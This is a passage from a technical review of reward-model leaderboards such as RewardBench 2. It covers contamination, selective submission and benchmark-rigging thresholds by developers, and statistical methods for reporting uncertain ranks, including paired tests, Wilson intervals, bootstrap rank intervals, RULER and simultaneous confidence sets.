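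Skywork also compared reward models with human judgments on an internal test set. V2-Llama-3.1-8B agreed with people 81.2% of the time, ahead of GPT-4o at 74.3% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 72.1%. The smaller V2-Qwen3-1.7B reached 71.0%, although it averages more than four points above both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the public benchmarks. On PPE Preference, the public benchmark closest to this test, those three models all score about 67.5, so V2-Qwen3-1.7B's higher average comes from the other benchmarks. The internal test may favour Skywork's models, since the annotators could have followed the same guidelines used for the training data.

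The added evidence makes it more likely that the V2 series as a whole is an improvement, but it doesn't answer Wang's question about the 40M model, which neither test includes.

### Signs of fitting across the leaderboard

Malik and colleagues found that agreement between the two versions of RewardBench was weaker for outside models than for their own. They see this as a sign of potential "metric capture", meaning that outside developers may have fitted their models to the original version. Malik and colleagues had tuned their own models for results in use or trained them for open-ended exploration.

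The difference in correlation is weaker evidence of fitting than it appears. The Pearson correlation between the two versions is 0.87 across the 24 older models in Skywork's table, nearly all of which are common entries on the RewardBench leaderboard. It is 0.97 for the 17 models that Malik and colleagues used in their PPO experiment, but 0.90 without the three they deliberately made bad. Most of the gap therefore comes from range restriction. Outside models also vary more in their base models and input formats, which could lower the correlation without any fitting.

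A more direct test would compare the RewardBench 2 scores of models that score the same on the original RewardBench. Models that outside developers had fitted to the original should do worse than models whose developers never looked at their RewardBench scores. The 39-dataset experiment comes close to this test and shows that some kinds of training data suit the original much better than RewardBench 2. It does not show that anyone chose the data for that reason.

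The shared origins of the top models are easier to establish. Many of the 16 related models in RewardBench's top 20 derive from Skywork's first models or train on Skywork's 80,000 preference pairs. Liu and colleagues read this as a sign that open reward models had not improved since September 2024.

Shared ancestry also means that the top 20 models' scores are not independent. If something in the common data suited RewardBench, the whole group would move ahead of models trained on other data, such as the InternLM2 reward models, whose developers used private preference pairs. The order within the group might hardly change, so the ranking would be least reliable for a developer choosing between a model from the group and one trained on other data.

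### How many tasks a developer would need to train on

Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, ask how easily a developer could reach first place by training on part of a benchmark. They assume that training on a task raises the model's score on that task and changes nothing else. For a leaderboard that ranks by the plain average of m tasks, let Δ be the gap between the leader's average and the target model's. Let G₍₁₎ ≥ G₍₂₎ ≥ … be the most the target could gain on each task, sorted from largest to smallest. The smallest number of tasks that is enough to reach first place is

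$$k = \min\left\{k : \sum_{i=1}^{k} G_{(i)} \ge m\Delta\right\}$$

The developer simply takes the tasks with the most room for improvement until the gains cover the total gap.

RewardBench 2's six domains can serve as a hypothetical example. The target is an 8B reward model from the Allen Institute, ranked 20th on Malik and colleagues' list. The leader is Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B.

| Domain | Prompts | Leader | Target | Largest possible gain |
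|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise instruction following | 160 | 66.3 | 44.4 | 55.6 |
| Math | 183 | 77.6 | 61.7 | 38.3 |
| Factuality | 475 | 84.6 | 74.3 | 25.7 |
| Ties | 102 | 81.2 | 76.4 | 23.6 |
| Safety | 450 | 96.7 | 89.6 | 10.4 |
| Focus | 495 | 98.4 | 90.7 | 9.3 |
| Sum of the six scores | | 504.8 | 437.1 | |

The target needs another 67.7 points in total. Instruction following can add at most 55.6, and including math raises the possible gain to 93.9, so k = 2. The Allen Institute's 70B model, in 11th place, is only 48.5 points behind and could take first place with about 78 more correct answers in instruction following alone. If each prompt counted equally, it would need about 158 more, which that domain alone could not supply. Giving domains of different sizes equal weight therefore makes the smallest ones the easiest to exploit.

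Gordienko and colleagues calculated k for each model on two large language model benchmarks, using four ways of combining tasks. The table gives the median number of tasks.

| Ranking rule | MMLU (57 subjects, 22 models) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks, 4,507 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 16 | 13 |
| Median score | 23 | 12 |
| Majority of tasks won against each rival | 29 | 12 |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 | 22 |

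Mean win rate, the average share of models that a model matches or beats on each task, was the hardest to exploit. Winning a task by a wide margin counts no more than winning it narrowly. Finding the smallest set of tasks under this rule is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case, but ordinary software found it for both benchmarks. Like average rank, though, mean win rate can reorder two models when others join or leave the pool.

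These counts assume that training on a task raises its score to perfect. In the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, three copies of each benchmark raised the average by only 10.8 points. With gains of that size, a developer would need more tasks and might never reach first place. The theorem is best used to compare scoring rules before a benchmark is published, and it cannot be used to detect whether anyone has exploited the benchmark.

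### Selective submission

A developer can also test many models and publish only the best result. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta tested 27 private versions on Chatbot Arena leading up to the Llama 4 release, and that Google tested 10 between January and March 2025. According to the paper's conference abstract, the provider with 27 versions then made one model public, in second place on the leaderboard.

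Singh and colleagues submitted the same 8B model twice, without telling the organisers, to see what a developer could gain from several submissions. The two copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a 32B model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the confidence intervals of the identical copies overlap, so the difference between their scores is ordinary noise. That is correct, but a developer who can keep the better of two noisy scores still benefits. LMArena also says that any provider may submit as many private versions as it has capacity to test, and larger companies submit more because they develop more models.

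The size of the advantage is uncertain. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports in one passage that testing 10 versions raised the best simulated score by about 100 points, but in another it gives 50 points for 20 versions. Most of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. This resembles the effect of Arena votes on PPE Preference scores. Access to Arena data is uneven, with Google and OpenAI each receiving about a fifth and 83 open-weight models together receiving about 30%.

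Selective submission is easier on reward model benchmarks than on Chatbot Arena. Most of these benchmarks publish their prompts, responses and labels, so a developer can score hundreds of versions privately and leave no record. Selection can also be open and honest. For example, Malik and colleagues list the best of their own reward models for each combination of base model and training data, chosen across settings and random seeds.

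### Private tests, disclosure labels and fresh prompts

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists common defences for a fixed test set, including encrypted files and canary strings. A canary string is a unique piece of text that a benchmark's creators add to its files so that developers can find and remove copies from training data. It helps careful developers avoid training on the test set by accident, but it doesn't prevent them from choosing models by their benchmark scores.

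A private test set gives better protection because developers cannot train on items they have never seen. Wang suggests that some reward model benchmarks should keep their data closed for this reason. But closed data also makes errors harder to find. Outside researchers could discover the flawed answer formats in RewardBench's math section only because the data was public. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines the risks of relying on private evaluators and counts Chatbot Arena and Scale AI's leaderboards as examples.

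A test set is easier to keep private when evaluating scalar reward models than when evaluating LLM judges. An evaluator can download an open reward model and run it without sending the test anywhere, but using a judge behind a company's API means sending the company every prompt. Scores also leak information about the test if a developer can submit many versions of a model. Singh and colleagues recommend a publicly stated limit on private submissions, such as three at a time per provider, and permanent publication of every score. Both rules would suit a private reward model benchmark.

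Wang's more immediate proposal is to label each leaderboard entry as open-source (with its training data), open-weight or closed. Under the existing contamination flag, developers can be penalized for publishing their data. Skywork was flagged after publishing its data in 2024, while a developer who published nothing could not be caught the same way. Wang compares the situation to George Akerlof's "market for lemons", in which buyers cannot judge quality and honest sellers leave. Labels would let readers see which scores outsiders can check. Those scores may still be contaminated, since Preference 700K is public and matches more RewardBench prompts than Skywork's data did.

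Using new prompts is the most direct way to address accidental overlap. Malik and colleagues took most of RewardBench 2's prompts from unpublished conversations and checked the whole set for overlap with twenty widely used tests of language models. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) instead uses only benchmarks released no more than a month before its base model. Both approaches stop working once the data is public and new base models train on it.

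Some coding benchmarks continually add new problems and record their dates, so that evaluators can use only those newer than a model's training data. This is harder for reward models, because each new prompt also needs several responses and a reliable label. Programs can label responses with little effort when the task is code or following precise instructions. For factuality or general helpfulness, people would have to review responses for every update, so a small private set that the organisers replace every few months may be more realistic than a large one.

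## Statistical methods for reporting uncertain ranks

Replacing a benchmark's prompts with new ones of the same kind would change every score a little, and some models would swap places. The results on the existing prompts are enough to estimate the size of these changes. Most methods start from a table with one row per prompt and one column per model, such as the one in the Stanford database for RewardBench 2.

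### The standard error of a six-domain average

A score p̂ on N prompts has a standard error of √(p̂(1 − p̂)/N). This is the typical distance between the measured score and the true score, which the model would get on an unlimited supply of similar prompts. The measured score lies within 1.96 standard errors of the true score about 95% of the time.

RewardBench 2's six domains share no prompts, so their errors are independent and their squared standard errors add up. If p̂_k is the score in domain k and n_k its number of prompts, the plain average of the six has a standard error of

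$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{6}\sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\frac{\hat p_k(1-\hat p_k)}{n_k}}$$

The table applies this to INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, which scores 76.5 overall, using the domain scores that Malik and colleagues report.

| Domain | Prompts | Score | Standard error (points) | Share of the overall variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | 74.1 | 2.0 | 9% |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | 41.9 | 3.9 | 34% |
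| Math | 183 | 69.9 | 3.4 | 26% |
| Safety | 450 | 96.4 | 0.9 | 2% |
| Focus | 495 | 90.3 | 1.3 | 4% |
| Ties | 102 | 86.2 | 3.4 | 26% |

The squared standard errors add up to 45, whose square root is 6.7, and a sixth of that is 1.1 points. This calculation treats the Ties score as a share of prompts, which is only approximately right.

The three smallest domains contain 24% of the prompts but produce about 85% of the variance. If every prompt counted equally, the standard error would drop to 0.8 points.

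The scores in 8th to 15th place span only 1.4 points, little more than one standard error of a single score. INF-ORM's 95% interval goes from 74.3 to 78.7 and includes the published scores of every model from 6th to 16th place.

### Comparing two models on the same prompts

To find out whether one model is better than another, it is more precise to test the difference between them directly. Both models face the same prompts, so an unusually hard set lowers both scores and mostly cancels out of the difference. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, give the formulas for paired and unpaired comparisons. When every result is right or wrong, the paired version depends mainly on the prompts where the models disagree. If only model A is right on b of the N prompts and only model B is right on c, then

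$$\text{SE}_{A-B} = \frac{1}{N}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{N}}$$

Suppose that on 475 factuality prompts, A gets 380 right (80%) and B gets 361 right (76%). An unpaired calculation gives the 4-point difference a standard error of 2.7 points, so chance could easily explain it. But if the models disagree on only 57 prompts, with A right on 38 and B on 19, the paired standard error is 1.6 points, and the difference is 2.5 standard errors from zero. Treating each disagreement as a coin flip gives almost the same answer, since a split at least as uneven as 38 to 19 would occur only about 2% of the time if the models were equally good.

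Readers often check instead whether the two models' separate intervals overlap. In this example they do, since A's interval is 76.4 to 83.6 and B's is 72.2 to 79.8. Intervals that don't overlap show a difference at the 95% level, but the scores may still differ at that level when the intervals overlap. For two independent scores with equal standard errors, the intervals stop overlapping only when the gap between the scores exceeds 3.9 standard errors, while a direct test detects a gap of 2.8. When the models tend to succeed and fail on the same prompts, the direct test can detect an even smaller gap. Ayyagari used a paired test for this reason when counting neighbouring chatbots on a leaderboard that were statistically indistinguishable.

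On RewardBench 2, the unpaired standard error of the difference between two models' scores is about 1.6 points, so the scores would have to be 3.1 points apart for the difference to be statistically significant. If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the required gap falls to 2.2 points. Separating 8th from 15th place would take a correlation of about 0.8. This is possible because the models in those places, QRM-Gemma-2-27B and Skywork's Gemma-based v0.2 model, are closely related. The correlation can't be calculated from the published averages, only from the models' results on each prompt.

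### When a benchmark is too small for the usual formula

The 1.96 rule relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results is roughly normally distributed. Bowyer and colleagues tested how well this holds for small benchmarks by simulating thousands of test sets with known true accuracies. With 100 items, the 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Ordinary bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the items, were also too narrow.

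The worst failures occur near 0% and 100%. In the JudgeBench results, o3-mini (high) got all 42 coding pairs right. The usual formula gives this score a standard error of zero, as if perfect performance were certain. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval instead:

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2N} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{N} + \frac{z^2}{4N^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{N}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

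For 42 correct answers out of 42, the interval runs from 91.6% to 100%. They also recommend a Bayesian interval, which starts by treating every accuracy from 0 to 100% as equally likely and gives 91.8% to 99.9%. The same method can estimate the probability that one model is truly better than another, which is easier to interpret than a significance test.

The main simulation somewhat favours the Bayesian method because it draws the true accuracies from the same uniform distribution that the method assumes. In simulations with other distributions, the Bayesian intervals still generally did at least as well as the usual ones.

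The Wilson correction matters less for scores near the middle of the scale. INF-ORM scored 41.9% on 160 instruction-following prompts, which gives an interval of 34.2% to 49.5% under the normal approximation and 34.5% to 49.6% under Wilson's method. Bowyer and colleagues also warn that a large total number of prompts does not justify the normal approximation if the benchmark consists of small, dissimilar parts. The six-domain formula accounts for the different domains, but it still relies on the approximation within each one.

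### Resampling prompts to get rank intervals

A standard error describes a score. To describe a rank, one has to ask how the whole ordering would change with new prompts. The bootstrap imitates new prompts by reusing the existing ones:

1. Draw N rows at random from the table of results, with replacement, so that some prompts appear several times and others not at all. For RewardBench 2, draw 475 factuality prompts, 160 instruction-following prompts and so on, to keep the domain sizes fixed.
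2. Calculate every model's score on the drawn prompts with the leaderboard's own formula.
3. Sort the models and record each one's position.
4. Repeat this several thousand times.

A model's rank interval is the middle 95% of its recorded positions. Drawing whole rows keeps the comparison paired, because all models are evaluated on the same resampled prompts.

This procedure overstates how certain the ranking is when models are equally good or nearly so. Suppose two models have the same true accuracy. A new test would put each one ahead half of the time. But the bootstrap resamples the existing test, where one model already leads by luck, so that model tends to stay ahead. If its lead is z standard errors, it stays ahead in a share Φ(z) of resamples, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Averaged over all the leads that luck could produce, this share is 75%. A larger benchmark doesn't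 help, because the lucky lead and the bootstrap's noise shrink at the same rate.

The repair is to draw fewer prompts than the benchmark has, which statisticians call the m-out-of-N bootstrap. Smaller resamples are noisier, so the lucky gap matters less. For two equally good models, the observed leader stays ahead in an average share of

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\sqrt{\frac{m}{N}}$$

of resamples. With N = 500, this is 75% for m = 500, 70% for m = 268 and 59% for m = 41. The share approaches the correct 50% only when m is a tiny fraction of N.

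Very small resamples also make real differences between models harder to detect. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, simulated two models with true accuracies of 50% and 60% on 500 tasks. The better model would rank first on about 99.9% of new tests. It ranked first in 96.9% of resamples with m = 268, but in only 80.8% with m = 41.

### RULER and the winner's curse

The model at the top of a leaderboard usually got there partly through luck, so its score tends to overstate its true performance. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder has often overestimated the prize. The size of this bias depends on how many close rivals the model has. If eight reward models were equally good, with standard errors of 1.1 points and a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, the best score on RewardBench 2 would be too high by 1.1 points on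 average.

Xu and colleagues use one set of m-out-of-N resamples to correct for this and to describe the uncertainty in the ranking. By default, each resample contains m = N^0.9 tasks, rounded down. They call the result a Rank Uncertainty and Leaderboard Evaluation Report (RULER), which has four parts.

**Score correction.** Let ŝ_j be model j's score on the full benchmark and ŝ_j^(b) its score in resample b, and let j_b(k) be the model in position k in that resample. With B resamples, the correction for position k is

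$$\hat b(k) = \sqrt{\frac{m}{N}}\;\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\left(\hat s^{(b)}_{j_b(k)} - \hat s_{j_b(k)}\right)$$

The term in brackets is how far the model in position k scored above its own full-benchmark score. The square root scales this excess down because chance affects scores more on small resamples than on the full benchmark.

Entry R̂_jk of the rank probability matrix is the share of resamples in which model j takes position k. Models that tie in a resample split the tied positions equally.

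**Rank intervals.** If Q_j(u) is the first position at which model j's cumulative share reaches u, its interval is

$$\left[\,Q_j(\alpha/2),\; Q_j(1-\alpha/2)\,\right]$$

The default α is 0.2, which gives 80% intervals.

**Tiers.** The first tier starts with the top model. Each next model down joins the current tier if all the intervals in that tier would still share at least one position. Otherwise, it starts a new tier.

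In this invented example, models A, B and C score 80, 78 and 69 on a set of 100 prompts. The table shows four resamples of 63 prompts each, with scores rounded to whole points.

| Resample | A | B | C | First place | Its excess over its own full score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83 | 79 | 70 | A | +3 |
| 2 | 76 | 79 | 66 | B | +1 |
| 3 | 81 | 75 | 71 | A | +1 |
| 4 | 78 | 81 | 68 | B | +3 |

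The average excess is 2 points. Multiplying it by √(63/100) = 0.79 gives a correction of 1.6 points, which lowers A's score from 80 to 78.4. The same calculation for second place gives −1.6, which raises B's score from 78 to 79.6. The correction estimates how lucky the holder of a position tends to be, whichever model that is, so B's higher corrected score doesn't mean that B is better than A, and one shouldn't use the corrected scores to re-rank the models.

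With thousands of resamples, the rank probability matrix might look like this:

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 80% interval | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 65% | 33% | 2% | 1–2 | 1–2 |
| B | 34% | 62% | 4% | 1–2 | 1–3 |
| C | 1% | 5% | 94% | 3 | 2–3 |

At the 80% level, A and B form the leading tier and C is in a tier by itself. At the 95% level, all three intervals include second place, so the models form a single tier. A claim that two models are in different tiers therefore needs to include the level used.

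#### Validation

Xu and colleagues tested the correction by randomly splitting benchmarks in half. They ranked the models on one half and checked the scores on the other, with 200 splits for each of 14 benchmarks. The correction reduced the average error in the top model's score from 2.38 to 0.73 points and cut the error for positions two to five by about half. The winner's curse is about 1.4 times as large with half the tasks, so this test exaggerates the problem compared with full benchmarks.

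They also simulated 100 copies of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, using known true scores. The table compares several ways of correcting the winner's score.

| Correction | Average overstatement | Typical error in one leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.41 | 1.97 |
| m-out-of-N bootstrap | 0.21 | 1.55 |
| Ordinary bootstrap | 0.46 | 1.62 |
| Splitting the tasks in half | 0.06 | 1.64 |
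| Empirical Bayes (shrinking scores towards the average) | 1.10 | 1.75 |

The m-out-of-N bootstrap removes most of the average overstatement caused by picking a winner. The corrected score on any one leaderboard is still typically off by about 1.5 points, because most of the ordinary sampling error remains.

The correction can also be too large when the winner is clearly ahead. In the simulation with accuracies of 50% and 60%, the actual winner's curse was less than 0.01 points, but the average correction was 0.18 points. With only 50 tasks, the results were erratic. On LiveBench's instruction-following tasks, the error fell from 7.8 to 3.2 points, while on the airline part of Tau2-Bench, a test of customer-service agents, the estimate went from 4.4 points too high to 1.6 points too low.

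#### The audit of 14 benchmarks

Xu and colleagues then applied RULER to the full versions of the 14 benchmarks. The correction to the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points and exceeded one point on seven benchmarks. Twelve benchmarks had more than one model in the leading tier. The table shows six of the 14.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Models | Top score | Corrected | Models in the leading tier |
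|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.2 | 78.3 | 13 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | 208 | 77.8 | 77.3 | 3 |
| WildBench | 988 | 63 | 79.8 | 79.7 | 2 |
| Tau2-Bench, airline | 50 | 7 | 69.0 | 65.9 | 5 |
| Tau2-Bench, telecom | 114 | 7 | 98.3 | 98.1 | 1 |
| LiveBench, instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.8 | 82.9 | 19 |

During 2025, the top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times, but seven of those increases were smaller than the estimated overstatement of 0.9 points. The benchmark's leading tier grows from 13 models at the 80% confidence level to 24 at 95% and 29 at 99%.

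None of the 14 benchmarks ranks reward models, but the method would also work for RewardBench 2 if each of its six domains were resampled separately. Scores at the top of that leaderboard are more spread out than on SWE-bench Verified, with a 2-point gap between first and second place, so the largest effects would probably appear in the middle of the ranking.

Halving the winner's curse takes about four times as many tasks. Xu and colleagues estimate that, on SWE-bench Verified, it takes about 630 tasks to get the curse below one point and about 2,500 to get it below half a point.

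### Confidence sets that cover every rank at once

RULER's rank intervals summarise how the ranks varied across resamples. Xu and colleagues say the intervals are not guaranteed to contain all the true ranks at once. Mogstad, Romano, Shaikh and Wilhelm developed a method that provides this guarantee, at least for large samples. Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues (2024) describe the steps and supply software in *csranks*.

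For a single model j, the method compares it with every other model k through the interval

$$\hat s_j - \hat s_k \pm c \cdot \text{SE}_{jk}$$

The multiplier *c* is larger than 1.96 because all the comparisons have to be right at the same time. The software simulates random errors with the same correlations as the real scores and records the largest error, in standard errors, among all the comparisons. It then sets *c* so that this largest error stays below *c* in 95% of the simulations. If *a* of the *J* models are significantly better than model *j* and *w* are significantly worse, the plausible ranks for *j* run from *a* + 1 to *J* − *w*. To cover every model's rank at once, the simulation takes the largest error over all pairs of models, which makes *c* even larger.

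Malik and colleagues' ranking of 21 models can illustrate the drawback of these guarantees. The figures assume a standard error of 1.1 points for each model and a correlation of 0.5 between their errors.

| Claim | Multiplier | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|
| One pair of models, chosen in advance | 1.96 | 2.2 points |
| One model's rank, from 20 comparisons | 2.9 | 3.2 points |
| All 21 ranks together, from 210 comparisons | 3.6 | 4.0 points |

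INF-ORM is joint 9th in this list. Four models lead it by more than 3.2 points and three trail it by more than that, so its rank, considered alone, could be anywhere from 5th to 18th. When the sets must cover all 21 ranks at once, its range grows to at least 4th to 20th. A leaderboard that printed these sets would look much less informative than the usual one, whose precision is mostly false.

Many readers only want to know which models could be the best. Chetverikov and colleagues also construct a set that contains all the true top τ models with 95% confidence, for any chosen τ. For τ = 1, the set includes every model that is not significantly worse than any other. Under the same assumptions, this set would include the top three models on RewardBench 2 and narrowly exclude the fourth.

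The software can also narrow the sets without weakening the guarantee. After it establishes some differences, it removes those comparisons and calculates a smaller multiplier for the rest.

These guarantees hold only approximately for small test sets. *Finite- and Large-Sample Inference for Ranks using Multinomial Data* (2024) gives a version that holds at any sample size, but it applies to polls in which each respondent chooses one option. An accuracy benchmark doesn't have this structure, because several reward models can be right on the same prompt. For two models, the exact method reduces to the coin-flip calculation used above for the split of 38 to 19.

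### Estimating how reliable each judge is

When several LLM judges supply the verdicts, treating them as equally reliable can make a ranking look more certain than it is. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, extend the Bradley-Terry model to account for differences between judges. If models i and j have quality scores s_i and s_j, the probability that judge k prefers i is

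$$P(i \succ j \mid k) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\gamma_k (s_i - s_j)}}$$

The number γ_k describes how sharply judge k responds to a difference in quality. For a quality gap of 1, a judge with γ = 4 prefers the better model 98% of the time and a judge with γ = 0.25 only 56% of the time. The method estimates the quality scores and the γ values together from the verdicts, without reference labels. A judge with a low γ has less influence on the ranking.

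Pooling these two judges equally would distort the scores. When the true quality gap is 1, the better model wins 77% of the pooled verdicts, which corresponds to a gap of 1.22 in an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. When the true gap is 2, it wins 81%, which corresponds to 1.46, so the estimated gap grows by only about 20% when the true gap doubles. No single set of scores fits both results, and collecting more verdicts would not fix that. In simulations by Xu, Tan and colleagues, the ordinary model's 95% intervals contained the true values less often as the number of verdicts grew, because the intervals narrowed around the wrong values. The extended model's intervals stayed close to 95% coverage and were also shorter.

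A high γ shows only that a judge agrees with the judges' combined ranking. If most of the judges prefer long answers, the method will treat that preference as quality and give little weight to a judge that ignores length. The theory also assumes that verdicts are independent. When many verdicts concern the same few questions, as on MT-Bench, the intervals will probably be too narrow.

A small set of human labels can reveal an error that all the judges share. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate how often one model fails by combining a few human labels with many labels from a judge. They use the relationship

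$$P(\text{judge reports a failure}) = \text{FPR} + (\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})\,\theta$$

where θ is the true failure rate, TPR is the share of real failures that the judge catches and FPR is the share of good responses that it wrongly reports. If a judge reports failures in 30% of responses, with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 10%, the true failure rate is (0.30 − 0.10)/0.70, or 29%. Shen and colleagues use the human labels to limit the plausible values of both rates, which steadies the estimate when labels are scarce.

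The same formula shows how a biased judge can reverse a ranking, although the method itself does not rank models. Suppose the same judge detects only 50% of another model's failures, perhaps because it is biased toward that model's style, and reports failures in 26% of its responses. The second model's true failure rate is (0.26 − 0.10)/0.40, or 40%, even though it looks better than the first.

### Adding the variation between domains and benchmarks

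Resampling prompts shows how ranks would change with new prompts from the same sources, labelled and scored in the same way. It doesn't account for other changes, such as weighting the same domains differently, which can put QRM-Gemma-2-27B ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro, or replacing an LLM judge, which can reorder a leaderboard. Contamination is a worse problem because adding contaminated prompts narrows the interval around an inflated score. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that RULER takes the released responses and judge verdicts as given and does not correct for contamination or selective reporting.

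Treating the domains as a sample too can close part of this gap. The evaluator draws six domains with replacement, then draws prompts within each. A simple approximation takes the standard deviation, s_d, of the six differences between two models' domain scores and estimates the standard error of the average lead as s_d/√6. The table compares this with the standard error from prompts alone, without pairing.

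| Comparison on RewardBench 2 | Lead | Standard error, prompts only | 95% interval | Standard error, domains as a sample | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro over QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 2.8 | 1.6 | −0.3 to 5.9 | 6.5 | −13.8 to 19.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B over Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 5.8 | 1.6 | 2.6 to 8.9 | 2.4 | −0.3 to 11.9 |

Treating domains as a sample makes Gemini's interval more than five times as wide, because Gemini's lead varies widely between domains. Among the 21 models, Gemini ranks first in math and last in Focus, so its overall rank depends heavily on which domains the benchmark includes. The two Skywork models have more similar strengths, and their interval only doubles.

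One can also resample whole benchmarks. Skywork's comparison covers 24 older reward models on seven benchmarks. One can draw seven benchmarks from this set with replacement, take each model's median rank, and repeat. The resulting 80% interval is 1st to 2nd place for INF-ORM and 3rd to 24th for QRM-Gemma-2-27B, whose rank varies much more between benchmarks. Resampling the prompts of RewardBench 2 could not have shown this variation between benchmarks, though a faulty set-up may account for part of QRM-Gemma-2-27B's range.

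Six domains are too few for this kind of resampling to work well. Skywork's Llama-based model beats the Qwen-based one in all six, so it would come out ahead in every resample of domain scores, which would show no uncertainty about their order. However, the interval in the table, which uses a multiplier of 2.57 to allow for having only six values, just includes zero. With six values, the ordinary bootstrap interval for an average is roughly 30% too narrow. Any given domain is also missing from about a third of resamples, and fewer than 2% of resamples contain all six.

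In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) measured this effect on SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 tasks come from 12 software repositories. Each test used 40 tasks from a limited number of repositories, and Qiu resampled whole repositories to get a 95% interval.

| Repositories | Tasks from each | Intervals that contained the true score |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5 | 91% |
| 4 | 10 | 82% |
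| 2 | 20 | 53% |
| 1 | 40 | 0% |

If domains are like repositories in this respect, six domains would fall between the first two rows of the table. The results may be worse than that, because RewardBench 2's domains differ more from one another than software repositories do.

Resampling whole groups doesn't always give a more cautious result. When Xu and colleagues resampled all tasks from the same repository together, the leading tier of SWE-bench Verified shrank from 13 models to four. This may be partly because they simulated a full-sized benchmark rather than a smaller one, so the models' positions varied less. They describe this analysis as a stress test because the benchmark has so few repositories.

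Qiu suggests estimating the variation between sources from earlier results instead. If a share ρ of the variance in results lies between sources, and a test takes V problems from each source, its standard error grows by a factor of about

$$\sqrt{1 + (V-1)\rho}$$

compared with a test that takes every problem from a different source. On GSM-Symbolic, which makes many variants of each school mathematics problem, ρ is about 0.74. Ten variants of each of ten problems therefore give a standard error 2.8 times as large as 100 unrelated problems would. Widening the usual intervals by this factor restored their coverage to between 93% and 98%.

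For reward models, the sources could be the domains of all existing benchmarks, of which there are far more than six. Whether an interval should include this extra variation depends on what the developer wants to know. RewardBench 2 uses six deliberately chosen domains, and a developer who cares about exactly those six, equally, can keep them fixed and resample only the prompts. A developer whose users will make other kinds of requests needs the wider interval that includes the extra variation.
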